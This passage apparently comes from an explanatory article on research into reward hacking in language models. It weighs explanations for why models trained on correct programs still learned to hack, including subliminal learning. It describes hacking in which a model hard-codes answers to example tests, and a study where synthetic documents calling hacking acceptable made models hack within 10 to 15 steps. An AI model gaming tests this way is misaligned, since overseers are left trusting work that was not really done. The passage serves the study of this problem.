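Any hacks the filter missed are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers found two or three that the judging model had missed, and they removed them. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge because the model picked one of two given programs.

Filtering is also unlikely to have skewed the selection of problems much. It could have done so if the instruction led to hacks wherever hacking was natural. The remaining examples would then come from problems where hacking made little sense, and the model could get no closer to it than talking about passing the tests. But the researchers drew ten solutions for each problem. Even if the model hacked a problem 80 percent of the time, ten attempts would include at least one honest solution 89 percent of the time, so few problems should have dropped out.

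*Subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output through patterns with no visible connection to the trait, is harder to rule out. It works best when the two models share an origin. The effect also appeared in other models, which suggests that subliminal learning isn't the whole explanation, but the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which was trained on its own output. In a later comment, ariana_azarbal wrote that the suspicious reasoning and subliminal learning were probably both contributing. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help separate the two causes, but the post doesn't include this test.

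The result doesn't quite fit goal misgeneralisation either, since the training and test problems came from the same source. A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* pointed out, however, that removing the hacks is itself a difference between training and testing. The experiment is small and covers one kind of task, and the paper says this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

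### Fixing the check or fixing the data

A model that hard-codes the answers to example tests exploits the difference between passing those tests and doing the task. The designer can detect this by running the program on new inputs, and can fix much of the problem by adding those inputs to the tests that determine the reward. A model trained to copy solutions picks up the tendencies that produced them, including those in the instructions and reasoning behind them. New tests will reveal its hacks after training, but the designer can't use tests to identify the problematic training examples if every program in them is correct. The designer would have to inspect the reasoning as well, or avoid collecting examples under instructions that encourage hacking.

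Training text can affect reward hacking even if it contains no solutions. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained some copies of their model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. These copies learned to hack faster and more reliably than the others, and nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. The documents also taught the model about the tricks, so we can't tell whether that information or the description of hacking as acceptable caused the effect.
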